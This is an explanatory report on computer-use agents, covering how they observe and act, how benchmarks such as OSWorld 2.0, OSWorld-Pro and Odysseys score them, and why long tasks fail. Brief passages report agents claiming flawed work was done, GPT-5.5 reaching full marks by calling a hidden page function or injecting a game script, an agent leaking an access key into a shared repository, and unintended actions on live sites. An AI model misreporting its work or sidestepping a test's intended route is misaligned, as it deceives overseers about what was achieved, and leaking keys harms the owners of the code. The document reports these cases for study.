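# Computer-use agents across web, phone, CAD and video-editing software: what each interface demands

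## How a computer-use agent sees the screen, acts and is scored

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software. A person gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as "save this report under a new name". The agent then repeatedly observes the current state of the software and issues an action, such as a click or a typed command, until it declares the task done, gives up, or reaches a step limit. Some agents use only the graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the windows, buttons and menus that a person would see. Others type commands, run code, or combine these with the GUI.

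Early computer-use agents, which predate today's chatbots, learned by trial and error on simple web pages. Researchers then moved to large language models, and later to models that also take in images. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 87 agents and found that most research concerned websites and Android phones. Only 10 ran on desktop computers, where a great deal of professional work happens.

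### One turn of the loop

Say that a document called report.odt is open in LibreOffice Writer, a free word processor, and the instruction is to save it as report-final.odt.

The turn begins when the harness, the program that feeds the model observations and runs its actions, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model interprets the screenshot, identifying that the window belongs to Writer, the right document is open, and no dialog box is in the way. It then plans to open the File menu, choose Save As, type the new name and confirm. To click the File menu, the model has to work out where it is on the screen, say 62 pixels from the left edge and 41 from the top. Researchers call this step grounding. The model issues a click at that point and the harness performs it. For verification, the model checks a new screenshot, which should show the File menu open. If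 the click opened the neighboring Edit menu instead, the model needs to detect the error now, because its next click will otherwise hit whatever command is where it expected Save As.

The job takes perhaps five turns this way. It takes fewer if the model uses the keyboard shortcut for Save As, which needs no grounding, and fewer still if the harness accepts several actions at once. A "step" here means one call to the model, so an agent that batches its actions may do in one step what takes another agent six. This makes step counts from different harnesses hard to compare.

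Sager and colleagues also write the loop formally. At time *t* the computer is in a state *s_t*, which includes every running program and every file. The agent receives only an observation *o_t*, for instance a picture of the front window. Given the instruction *i*, it draws an action *a_t* from its policy π, the rule that gives each possible action a probability:

*a_t* ~ π( · | *o_t*, *i* )

A trajectory is the full record of observations and actions on one task. Much of the difficulty in computer use arises because *o_t* doesn't show everything in *s_t*. After the Save dialog closes, Writer's title bar shows the new name but not necessarily the folder, so a file saved in the wrong folder can look just like one saved in the right folder. The formula also leaves out memory. An invoice number from three screens ago is not in the current screenshot, so practical agents keep some of their earlier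 observations.

For a while, grounding was a main obstacle. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), models missed their coordinates, repeated the same action and failed when an unexpected window appeared. In ordinary office programs, that problem has largely gone. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports a December test on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Three models scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, and five models lost no points to faulty clicking, typing or saving. The remaining errors were mostly in reading, such as taking a wrong value from the page.

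### Four ways to see and act

An agent that uses screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard can work almost anywhere a person can. A screenshot shows layout, colour, and whether a picture is in the right place. It doesn't show what is below the scroll line, behind another window or inside a file, and any number in it is only pixels that the model must read correctly. Sager and colleagues note that most agents take a screenshot only after each action and assume that nothing changes in between, which is wrong when an email arrives or a video plays.

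Operating systems keep an accessibility tree, a structured list of a window's elements with their roles, names and values, for screen readers and similar software. A browser builds a comparable tree, the DOM, from a web page's code. With either one, an agent can find the element labeled "Save" without using pixel coordinates, read text exactly, and avoid guessing what a small icon means.

These trees depend on labels that developers supply, and many supply them badly or not at all. Sager and colleagues found that web pages and Android apps tend to have fairly orderly trees, while Windows desktop programs often have sparse ones. Some programs draw their contents on a canvas, a blank surface that the tree lists as a single element. Office for the web does this with much of its interface, so a spreadsheet that is clearly visible on screen has no readable grid in the page source. The trees can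 also be very large. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the raw trees ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), and the team had to filter them heavily.

Results on which view works better are mixed. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, adding the accessibility tree to the screenshot raised the share of tasks completed by OpenAI's GPT-4V from 5.26% to 12.17%, but lowered the share for Google's Gemini Pro Vision from 5.80% to 3.48%. On the web, the survey reports that text-reading agents did well on artificial pages with clean, uniform code but fell below 10% on realistic sites, where an agent using images reached up to 38%. Most likely, a tree helps to the extent that its labels are good and the model can handle its length.

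**The command line.** The agent types commands or runs scripts. One command can copy report.odt to report-final.odt, and a second can confirm that the new file exists. The agent can work with files, folders and text exactly, but it can't see the live state of open programs. If the user has typed a paragraph into Writer since the last save, the copy will lack it, and the command's output won't show this.

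Code is cheap where it suits the work. When Artificial Analysis gave models the same office tasks with code tools in place of the browser, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher. With code, an attempt by GPT-6.1 Terra cost about $0.09 instead of $0.17, and one by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 instead of $2.90. Office files suit code because libraries can open and edit them directly, but many professional file formats have no such library.

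An **application programming interface (API)** is a set of functions that a program's developer offers to other programs. A calendar might offer "create event", and Writer has a function that saves the open document under a given name, including any unsaved text. One call replaces a series of clicks and returns a definite answer. But an API covers only what the developer chose to expose, and someone has to connect each one to the agent by hand. Sager and colleagues regard most of these custom actions as shortcuts that raise scores on narrow benchmarks but do little for a general agent.

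An agent's action space is the set of operations its harness permits. A hybrid agent can use both the graphical interface and commands or code, and must decide which to use at each point.

### Why use the screen at all

Before agents that work from pictures of the screen, people automated software with scripts, which are fixed sequences such as "find the element with this identifier, click it, press Down eight times". *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) reports that scripts worked in controlled settings but broke when the interface changed, needed constant repair, and did not carry over to other applications.

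*Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), from OSWorld's maintainers at XLANG Lab, describes how about ten people spent about two months fixing more than 300 reported problems in the benchmark, many of them in its own scripts. One script pressed the Down key eight times to move the cursor to the ninth line of a document, which failed whenever Writer had not finished loading. Others relied on the structure of a web page and failed after the site changed it.

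An agent that looks at the screen on every turn can find a button that has moved and wait for a slow program to load. It can also operate software that has no API, which otherwise only a person could do. However, it may not do the same thing every time, as a script does.

### Scoring the result

Most benchmarks for these agents use execution-based scoring, in which a program checks the resulting state after the agent stops. For a task about deleting a shop's cookies from the browser, the program fetches the cookie data and looks for that shop. The score does not depend on the steps the agent took. This is an advantage over earlier tests, which compared each action with one recorded demonstration and so marked down other correct solutions.

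In a hypothetical task, an agent must change the year in the title of report.odt, save the result as report-final.odt, export a PDF copy, and leave the original file unchanged. A benchmark designer might write four checks and give each a weight.

| Check | Weight | An agent that forgets the PDF |
|---|---|---|
| report-final.odt exists | 0.2 | pass |
| Its title has the new year | 0.3 | pass |
| A PDF with the same title exists | 0.4 | fail |
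| report.odt has not changed | 0.1 | pass |

This agent earns a partial score of 0.6 on the task but scores 0 under binary completion, which counts a task only if every check passes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes the same distinction when it reports results for a whole benchmark. Binary accuracy is the share of tasks the agent finishes in full, and the partial score is the average credit per task.

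Binary completion and partial scores can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose one agent completes the first of two tasks and gets no credit on the second, for 50% on both measures. Another gets 0.6 on each task, for a partial score of 60% and a binary completion rate of zero. Someone who needs finished documents would want the first agent. Partial scores also depend on the designer's weights, and an agent that did nothing would get 0.1 here for leaving the original file alone.

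Both measures look only at the end state. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSWorld-Pro* that when every check concerns a final deliverable, an agent that fails at the first sub-goal and one that fails at the ninth both score zero. They split 305 tasks into 2,814 sub-goals, each an intermediate result that the next one needs, and had people label every step of the agents' trajectories. This exposed behaviour that an end check would miss, including runs in which Claude Opus 5 completed every sub-goal but also took unrelated steps, sometimes more than 50.

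Substitutes for a checking program have not worked very well. Sumyk and Kosovan asked five models to judge success from the final screenshot, and on OSWorld tasks the models agreed with the benchmark's verdict only 68% to 79% of the time. Sumyk and Kosovan attribute part of the disagreement to results that a single screenshot cannot show. The agent's own report is less reliable still. Among 400 finished attempts that lost points in Artificial Analysis' test, 349 ended with the agent reporting the work as done and mentioning no shortcoming. Checking programs sometimes reject valid work, but they do inspect the file.

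### From 12% to above 80%

The original OSWorld benchmark, which Xie and colleagues released in April 2024, shaped most of this work. It has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and the email client Thunderbird. About a quarter involve more than one application, and 30 are deliberately impossible, to test whether the agent will say so. The median task takes a person 112 seconds. The human testers, computer science students who had not used the software before, completed 72.4% of the tasks. The best model completed 12.2% by reading the accessibility tree, and no model working from screenshots alone passed 6%.

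By July 2025, when XLANG Lab published the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, the best system had reached about 61%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results as of August, lists leading models above 80%. That is higher than the students' 72.4%, but the students were new to the software and worked on the unrepaired tasks, so their score is only a loose comparison and not an upper limit.

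### The claim that no single model suffices

*OSWorld* distinguishes general models from specialised GUI models among the agents it compares. A general model is a large model with broad abilities, such as conversation and programming, that can also use computers. A specialised GUI model is trained mainly to read screens and issue interface actions. Specialised models are often smaller, and some systems use one only for grounding while a general model does the planning.

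A vertical domain is a professional field with its own software, conventions and standards of correctness. In computer-aided design (CAD), for example, a bracket with a hole two millimetres off is wrong even if the drawing looks good.

It is reasonable to argue that no single model is enough, because different interfaces call for different abilities. A phone agent needs to swipe, for example, while a video-editing agent needs some grasp of sound and time. Specialised models learn the interfaces in their training data and cover little beyond them. General models know more of the world but fall short in professional software. In *A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk of graphical user interface agents*, Wu and Yang (2026) support the premise that interfaces make different demands. They argue that web, phone and desktop agents differ in what they can observe, what their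 actions mean and how much damage a mistake can do, and that researchers should stop treating them as one thing.

The OSWorld scores suggest otherwise, at least on the desktop. Most of the models above 80% are general ones, with no separate specialist model to find the buttons. But the tasks are short and mostly stay within one everyday program. On the far longer workflows of *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the best model tested at its release finished only 20.6%. Different interfaces may well need different abilities, but one model could still have all of them. So the argument depends on its last step, which is whether general models fail in professional software, and whether they fail because they cannot work the interface or because they do not know the trade.

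## What one computer job is made of: an expense claim across several applications

An expense claim requires almost no professional knowledge, so a general model's failure on one is hard to attribute to a lack of expertise. The software is also ordinary, consisting of a word processor, an email service, a bank's website and an online form. Epoch AI describes the tasks in the original OSWorld as simple ones, such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet to a CSV file, and no single click in the claim is harder than those. But in one recorded attempt, the agent took 493 steps and still submitted the claim with mistakes.

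The claim is a task in *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark of long workflows that XLANG Lab released in June 2026. An employee who attended NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, and gave a talk at Stanford wants to claim back the registration fee, flights and accommodation. The instruction tells the agent to follow the employer's policy step by step. It also says that the receipts should be in the inbox, that the agent can confirm the charges in the bank account, and that an earlier report contains the employee's personal details. When the agent starts, the policy is open in LibreOffice Writer, and the browser has tabs for the email service, the bank and ExpenseFlow, the reimbursement portal.

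### The job, sub-task by sub-task

By step 9 the agent had reached the part of the policy that gives an account code for each type of expense (10120 for conference airfare, 10148 for a subsistence allowance) and lists the attachments to upload. It couldn't have worked out those codes from general knowledge. XLANG Lab uses the term "tutorial following" for the ability to take a procedure from a document and apply it to the case at hand. The agent also had to remember what it read, because it didn't start on the expense form until step 290.

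The agent then had to go through emails from the conference, an airline, Stanford and Airbnb, decide which ones counted as evidence for the claim, and extract the right figure from each. The receipt for four nights in Menlo Park lists $1,846.00 for the nights, $260.61 in service fees and $247.38 in taxes before the total of $2,353.99. An agent that copied the first figure would have read the screen accurately but claimed the wrong amount.

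The policy requires checking every charge against the bank's records. At step 249 the agent filtered the bank's transactions by travel and found two flights and two Airbnb stays to compare with the receipts. This comparison takes cross-source reasoning, which means carrying a fact from one application to another and recognising its counterpart there.

The form also asks for an employee number and a cost centre, which the agent can't find in any email or in the instruction. It had found both at step 139 by opening an expense report that the employee submitted earlier. XLANG Lab calls this implicit-state inference, which means working out where a missing fact must be. This is a mild case, since the instruction points to the old report.

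XLANG Lab's description of the job includes two more events, which the published steps of this run don't show. One is an email that arrives while the agent is working and changes the facts of the claim. In a talk on *OSWorld 2.0*, Mengqi Yuan, who co-led the project, described it as a pop-up with a changed number. The agent has to notice the message, revise its plan and recheck what it has already entered. In a purchase-order task from the same benchmark, a manager raises the hardware budget from $1,000 to $2,000 and switches the approved vendor while the agent is partway through the form, so the agent must work out which of the rows it has already filled in are now wrong.

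The remaining event is a conflict in the evidence that only the employee can settle. The original OSWorld instructed agents not to ask questions. Here they can ask a simulated user, a language model that answers from a fixed set of facts about the task. This depends partly on judging when to stop and ask, which agents sometimes do well. In a visa application, one agent noticed that a bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme cost $18,000, and it asked for a new certificate before submitting. It then noticed that the new certificate had the same account number and deposit date as the old one, and asked again.

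At step 274 the agent wrote a Python script that assembled three Word attachments from screenshots of the evidence. At step 290 it began filling in the portal, which is computer use in the narrow sense. It worked through the header, five expense lines, the allocation of each line to a budget, the attachments and an approver. Filling in the form took about 200 steps, roughly two fifths of the run.

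The last sub-task is to review the claim and submit it. The review means checking the finished form against the policy and the receipts, since a claim with errors can still reach the confirmation page. The agent submitted at step 492 and scored 0.76. It had entered the wrong location for some of the daily allowances and left a few images out of the attachments. Under binary completion the attempt scores zero, and a finance office would probably have sent the claim back too.

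In this run, the agent saw the relevant facts but failed to carry some of them over to the form, and it didn't check for omissions. Its mistakes didn't come from inaccurate clicking or a lack of professional knowledge.

### The benchmark behind the job

*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. Of the 108 tasks, 69.6% take more than an hour. These times are coarse because the two people who timed each task gave a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and XLANG Lab used the midpoints.

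About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators. They learned each field by reading tutorials and manuals and trying the software, and took ideas from Reddit discussions and their own work. Interviews with practitioners yielded good ideas but were expensive, so they contributed few tasks. The benchmark therefore mostly reflects professional work as well-prepared outsiders understand it.

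Real websites change their layout and block automated visitors, so XLANG Lab built copies of 31 of them, including the email service, bank and portal in the expense claim. It can reset each copy to a known starting state and send the agent new messages during a task.

A task has 27.25 checks on average. Yuan explained that they are weighted, so a detail on which the whole task depends earns far more than a correctly typed name. Each check is scored separately, so an agent that gets the early steps wrong can still get credit for later ones. Language models judge the few things that a program can't, such as whether an email suits its context, and these judgements make up 11.53% of the total score.

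XLANG Lab also tagged every task with the difficulties it contains. One task can have several tags, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Difficulty | What the agent has to do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | Reconcile facts from separate places | 46 (42.6%) |
| Visual-spatial precision | Get positions, shapes or timing exactly right | 45 (41.7%) |
| Implicit-state inference | Work out where to find an unstated fact | 43 (39.8%) |
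| Multi-item state tracking | Keep many rows, records or events consistent | 43 (39.8%) |
| Conflict disambiguation | Decide which of several contradictory sources to trust | 39 (36.1%) |
| Multimodal editing | Make or change images, video, sound or 3D objects | 30 (27.8%) |
| Tutorial following | Apply a procedure from a guide, a video or earlier work | 22 (20.4%) |
| Dynamic environment | Change the plan when new information arrives | 10 (9.3%) |
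| Streaming interaction | Act on a screen that keeps moving | 6 (5.6%) |
| Proactive interaction | Notice a problem and ask the user | 6 (5.6%) |

Reacting to the email and asking the employee a question belong to the rarest task groups, with at most 16 tasks between them, so the benchmark provides much less evidence on those abilities than on reconciling sources.

### The results of June 2026

XLANG Lab tested seven models, all working from screenshots, with a limit of 500 steps. The first three rows below show runs where the model could issue several actions per step, and the others show runs with one action per step.

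| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | $2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 179 | $7 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 174 | $4 |

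GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but completes fewer tasks, so the two ways of scoring rank them in opposite orders here. Opus 4.8 completes the most tasks, but each completed task costs about $350, against about $185 for Opus 4.7 and $195 for GPT-5.5. These figures are the cost of an attempt divided by the completion rate. They exclude the cost of checking which attempts succeeded, which for an expense claim means somebody going through the receipts again.

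Completion falls with the length of the task, measured by how long a person needs.

| Time a person needs | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Over 163 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

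XLANG Lab describes this as a collapse as tasks get longer, but the two stronger models' success rate hardly changes until somewhere past two hours, then drops steeply. The groups are small, so a single success among the 17 tasks in the longest group would have been 6%. Still, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each finished only one of the 38 longest tasks, which is unlikely to be luck.

A task's length only partly explains how hard it is for agents. Of the tasks a person can do in under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents, and 44.4% were hard. A person can close a drifting pop-up in a moment, but it may have moved by the time an agent has taken a screenshot, thought and clicked.

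### Where the steps go

XLANG Lab divided the runs into five-step windows and sorted the windows by activity. Visual grounding accounted for 15.5% of windows, working out what a tool or command does ("tool semantics") for 13.8%, extracting information for 12.8%, carrying out actions for 10.1% and verification for 9.8%. Recovering from errors and repairing them together accounted for less than 7% for every model. Even the best agent left four in five tasks unfinished, so the low share more likely means that agents missed their errors, or noticed them and carried on, than that they rarely made any.

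The team's reading of individual runs fits this. Agents failed to follow rules stated in the instructions, such as a file format, and missed messages that arrived midway. They guessed when they could have asked, and they submitted work without checking it against the request. In the video-editing tasks and those using FreeCAD, a CAD program, the output looked plausible but was inexact.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 earned similar partial scores but worked very differently. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files and programming interfaces in 77 of the 108 tasks, and mainly through the visible interface in only 5. Opus 4.7 relied mainly on the visible interface in 29 tasks, mainly on code in 15, and deliberately mixed the two in 51. GPT-5.5 labeled the approach used in each task, and people then checked the labels. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying XML directly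 and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a late approval in the chat.

Their weak points differ in the same way. Fifty of Opus 4.7's runs and 22 of GPT-5.5's were labelled as having trouble reading or locating things on the screen. Opus 4.7 was badly short of steps or time in 26 tasks, compared with one for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had the better partial score on tasks that need visual precision, 51.2% against 43.9%. Opus 4.7 was ahead on tasks where the agent ought to ask the user, 52.0% against 43.1%, but there are only six of these, so one task could account for the gap.

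Raw scores by difficulty can mislead. GPT-5.5 leads by 57.8% to 36.1% on screens that keep moving, but part of that lead doesn't come from better timing. In a hotel booking with a drifting pop-up, it read the website's source code, found the hidden function that opens the checkout page, called it directly and received full marks. In Chrome's dinosaur game, it injected a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys.

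XLANG Lab concludes that all current agents are weakest where a task depends on hidden or changing facts. Its raw scores don't show this very clearly, since Opus 4.7 averaged 50.4% on tasks with unstated facts and 52.5% on tasks with many items to track, both above its 43.9% for visual precision. XLANG Lab based this conclusion on an audit of three models' runs, which recorded whether the agent had reached a given difficulty and failed because of it. Such an audit identifies causes more directly than raw scores do, but it depends more on the auditor's judgement.

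An agent can complete a task and still cause harm. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned a full score on a healthcare programming project but pushed an access key to the shared repository along with the code. It had read the key in the file and treated it as an ordinary part of the program. XLANG Lab's separate safety check detected the leak, which the task score did not reflect.

### How small errors add up

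It may seem strange that an agent can get about half the marks and finish only a fifth of the work. Suppose a job has *n* checks, and the agent passes each with probability *p*, whatever happens on the others. The chance of passing them all is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. With 27 checks and a 95% chance on each,

0.95^27 ≈ 0.25

If errors fell at random across the checks, an agent that passed 95% of them would finish only a quarter of its jobs. At Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, it would finish about one in 11 million, so it would almost certainly complete none of the benchmark's 108 tasks. Opus 4.8 completed 20.6%, which would require passing about 94% of the checks if its errors were random.

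The errors must therefore be concentrated in some tasks and absent from others. The completed tasks, at full marks, account for 20.6 of the 54.8 points, so the remaining tasks average about 43%.

The calculation gives every task 27 checks, which is the average, and treats the partial score as the share of checks passed, ignoring their weights. It also assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that passing one check doesn't affect the chance of passing the next. Differences in the number of checks can't explain why the calculation fails, because at 54.8% per check a typical task would need fewer than three checks to give 20.6%. The weights can't explain it either, unless the agent failed only 6% of checks and those carried nearly half of the marks. So either the tasks differ in difficulty, or the checks depend on one another, or both. The totals alone don't show whether some tasks are easier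 or whether a single mistake, such as misreading a policy, causes several checks to fail.

There is some direct evidence that tasks differ in difficulty. A Stanford analysis of *OSWorld 2.0* results fitted a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing, to predict each result from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. Given one pass and one failure it had not seen before, the model gave the pass the higher chance of success about 94% of the time. Some of that accuracy comes from distinguishing strong agents from weak ones, so the figure overstates how much success depends on the task.

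People often apply the same multiplication to steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others. It has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Over the 493 steps of the expense claim, the chance would be under 1%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the idea to time. If the risk of failing is the same in every minute of work, the chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task, and an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of one length succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long.

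The results by length above don't follow such a curve. A curve that passed through 19% at a little over an hour would predict success on roughly half of the tasks under 45 minutes, but GPT-5.5 succeeded on 24% of them. Much of what stops these agents is evidently already present in the short tasks.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of calls to software services, checked the arithmetic by giving agents each segment of a chain alone and then the whole chain. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments alone, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% on chains of 20 segments, but it passed 72.7% of those chains. One reason is lenient grading, since a chain's score counts only the final answer and the earlier results that it depends on. The other is that an agent that passes the early segments of a chain tends to pass the later ones too.

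Assuming that steps fail independently can also make long jobs look easier than they are. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes an experiment with chains of small sums, each using the previous result. The first 24 sums were identical whether the chain had 24 or 48. Models got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain stopped there, but in only 573 of 800 when it went on to 48, so the longer assignment hurt accuracy before the extra sums began. Errors also tend to follow other errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in repeated runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use many tools, one call off the usual path was associated with a 22.7-point rise in the chance that the next call would also be off it.

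Catching a mistake early matters a great deal if each mistake makes the next more likely. In the simple model that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses, an agent's survival over a long run depends mainly on how quickly it detects an error and recovers. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* devoted less than 7% of their effort to detection and recovery.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits a job among three copies of the same model. A manager keeps a written record of the job's requirements and progress, and hands out one sub-task at a time. An executor starts each sub-task with a fresh memory. An auditor, which can look but not change anything, inspects the result, and the manager marks an item complete only on the auditor's evidence. For the expense claim, the account codes would be in the record, so the model would not have to remember them through 280 steps of clicking.

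With this harness, Qwen 3.7-Plus went from 2.8% to 8.3% on the full benchmark, or from three tasks to nine. Opus 4.7 went from 20.0% to 34.3% on a subset of about a third of the tasks. The Qwen comparison is imperfect because the 2.8% comes from XLANG Lab's run with one screen action per step, while Ma and colleagues let the model use commands as well as the screen. Even so, since the model was the same, record-keeping and checking seem to be a good part of what the agents had lacked.

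### Scoring the steps along the way

OSWorld-Pro, the sub-goal benchmark from Wang and colleagues at Nvidia, is built for questions the expense claim leaves open, such as whether an image is missing from an attachment because the agent never found the receipt, found it and then forgot it, or made a mistake uploading it.

A language model first drafts the sub-goals, an average of 9.2 per task, and people correct the list. Annotators then record four things about every step of an agent's run: which sub-goal it aims at, whether that sub-goal is possible, whether the step makes progress, and whether it completes the sub-goal. This took 5 to 20 hours per task. For new models, GPT-5.6 Sol does this labelling, reading a whole run at once. It matched the human verdict on 94.1% of sub-goals, close to the 95.6% for a second person. It was much worse at recognising impossible sub-goals, but the final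 scores count only sub-goals that people had judged possible.

Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible sub-goal in 75.7% of tasks, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld. The older Opus 4.8 did slightly better, at 77.7%. Weaker models' scores fell far more on the new benchmark. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld and 28.9% on the new one, so its high score on short tasks was a poor predictor of its performance on longer ones.

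Errors are bunched here too, and more so for Opus 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol completed 93.1% of the feasible sub-goals and Opus 5 only 85.6%, but Opus 5 finished slightly more tasks, 75.7% against 74.8%. If the tasks have similar numbers of sub-goals, Opus 5 missed well over half of them in the tasks it failed, and Sol missed about a quarter. Sol's failures are more often near misses that a person could finish, while Opus 5's leave a lot to do.

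OSWorld-Pro's tasks involve 3.45 applications on average, compared with 2.44 in *OSWorld 2.0*, yet agents complete far more of the OSWorld-Pro tasks, even though Opus 5 now scores 44.3% on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. The scoring methods differ, so the gap is approximate, but moving between programs can't be the main difficulty. *OSWorld 2.0* is probably harder because its programs contain receipts with four plausible amounts, rules that change, and facts in places that nobody mentions.

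Wang and colleagues also measure how often each type of action makes progress towards a feasible sub-goal. Opus 5 made progress on 89.0% of its clicks, 92.9% of its keyboard steps and 73.9% of its drags and pointer movements. Most models did worse at dragging, and Claude Sonnet 5 made progress only 44.9% of the time. MiniMax M3 struggled even with clicks, making progress on only 39.0% of them, often because it missed the button. A step without progress isn't always an error, since an agent may be checking its work, so these figures are more useful for comparing models than for measuring how often they make mistakes.

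Another measure is how long an agent keeps trying something that can't be done, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. Opus 5 spent 9.5 steps on an impossible sub-goal before moving on, and Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. In a job like the expense claim, with a limit of 500 steps, a few such attempts would use up many of the steps left for checking the form.

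## Web browsing: pages that change and goals with several routes

The expense claim ran on copies of websites, which XLANG Lab could reset before each attempt. Nobody can reset the open web.

Benchmarks handle changing web pages in different ways. Mind2Web, from 2023, stored snapshots of pages that an agent could read but not operate. WebArena runs its own working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and other sites. WebVoyager tests agents on 15 real websites. *Odysseys*, released in April 2026, also uses the live web, but its tasks are longer and span several sites. Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) had 248 people label their own Chrome browsing history as tasks. Of the benchmark's 200 tasks, the team wrote 30 from scratch and used GPT-5.4 to help develop the rest from these records.

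### An evening outfit from three sites

Every Odysseys task begins on a Google search page. In one, the user wants a green dress from the clothing brand Theory that is dressy enough for an evening event and can be delivered in the US. The agent must open the product page and note the name and price. Then it must find matching women's shoes in size 9.5 on a shoe site, and check whether ooShirts, which prints custom shirts, accepts orders with no minimum and how fast it ships. It should finish with a short summary and leave the dress and shoe pages open in separate tabs.

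The agent can get the dress's price and delivery details from the shop's text, but it has to judge mostly from the photos whether the dress suits an evening event. It then has to remember the colour and style while it browses another site with a different layout.

When GPT-5.4 looked for the shoes on the site of Margaux, a shoe brand, the page it opened stayed blank because the page's scripts failed. The agent typed an address that displays the page's source code and searched the code for sizes and stock. It found a block of structured product data, worked out that European size 40 was US size 9.5, confirmed that the shoe was in stock, and reconstructed the direct address for that size.

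The ooShirts question required only reading. The agent took 74 steps and scored 100%, meaning that a language model judged all four of the task's requirements satisfied. But the user had asked to compare the two product pages side by side, and the shoe page never displayed.

### What is particular to the web

A web page shows data stored on someone else's computer. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, argue that this remote, changing state sets web tasks apart more than the browser itself does. The same click can have different results depending on whether the user has logged in, what they did earlier in the session, and what other people or services have changed. After ten minutes, a file that an agent saved on a desktop is normally still there, but a pair of shoes in an online shop may have sold out.

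Logins are a problem for benchmarks too. Jang and colleagues discarded browsing records that required a login, and designed tasks that involve searching and comparing but not completing purchases. Such live benchmarks therefore test mostly what someone can do on a site without an account. The caution is reasonable because actions on live sites have real effects. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

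Many sites also load pictures or further results only when the visitor scrolls to them, and scripts may rebuild part of a page after it appears finished. An agent that takes its screenshot too early may see a shop page without its products. If a banner loads at the top between the screenshot and the click, everything below moves down and the click lands on the wrong item. In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues have the agent write browser scripts, which can wait until an element exists before acting on it.

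Most goals have several legitimate routes. A shopper can use the site's menus, its search box or Google, or edit the web address. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, tested whether telling the agent a route helps. They gave GPT-5.5 written guides to the pages and fields it would need, without the answers, and ran it on a 165-task subset of WebArena. With a limit of 25 steps, the agent completed 20 tasks with the guides that it failed without them, and failed 14 that it completed without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

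In the 20 tasks won, the average number of actions fell from 15.0 to 8.9. Four of the six net gains came from the shop's administration pages, where the route to a report is always the same. The agent lost two map tasks, one of them because an incomplete hint led it to the wrong café.

### Reading the page's code or its picture

On the web, the DOM and screenshots have much the same strengths and gaps as trees and screenshots do on the desktop. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent using screenshots may have to scroll and look again to find a button that the DOM already lists.

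However, *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) notes that the trees often don't match the displayed page. A button can be in the code while a pop-up covers it, and a screenshot would show the pop-up.

A common way to combine the DOM with a screenshot is to draw a numbered box around each element in the image. The model picks a number from the image, and the browser clicks that element. The boxes come from the DOM, so anything missing there gets no number. The agent in *Probe to Act* (2026) matches code to pixels only when needed, which lets it check a candidate before clicking and find targets that the DOM lacks. *Building Browser Agents* (2025), which draws on experience with agents in production, recommends the accessibility tree as the main view, with screenshots for charts, canvas editors and other visual content.

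Strong general models also switch views without being told to. GPT-5.4 opened a page's source code in 23 of its Odysseys runs. Claude Opus 4.6 used the browser's text search to rule out pages where a keyword had no matches.

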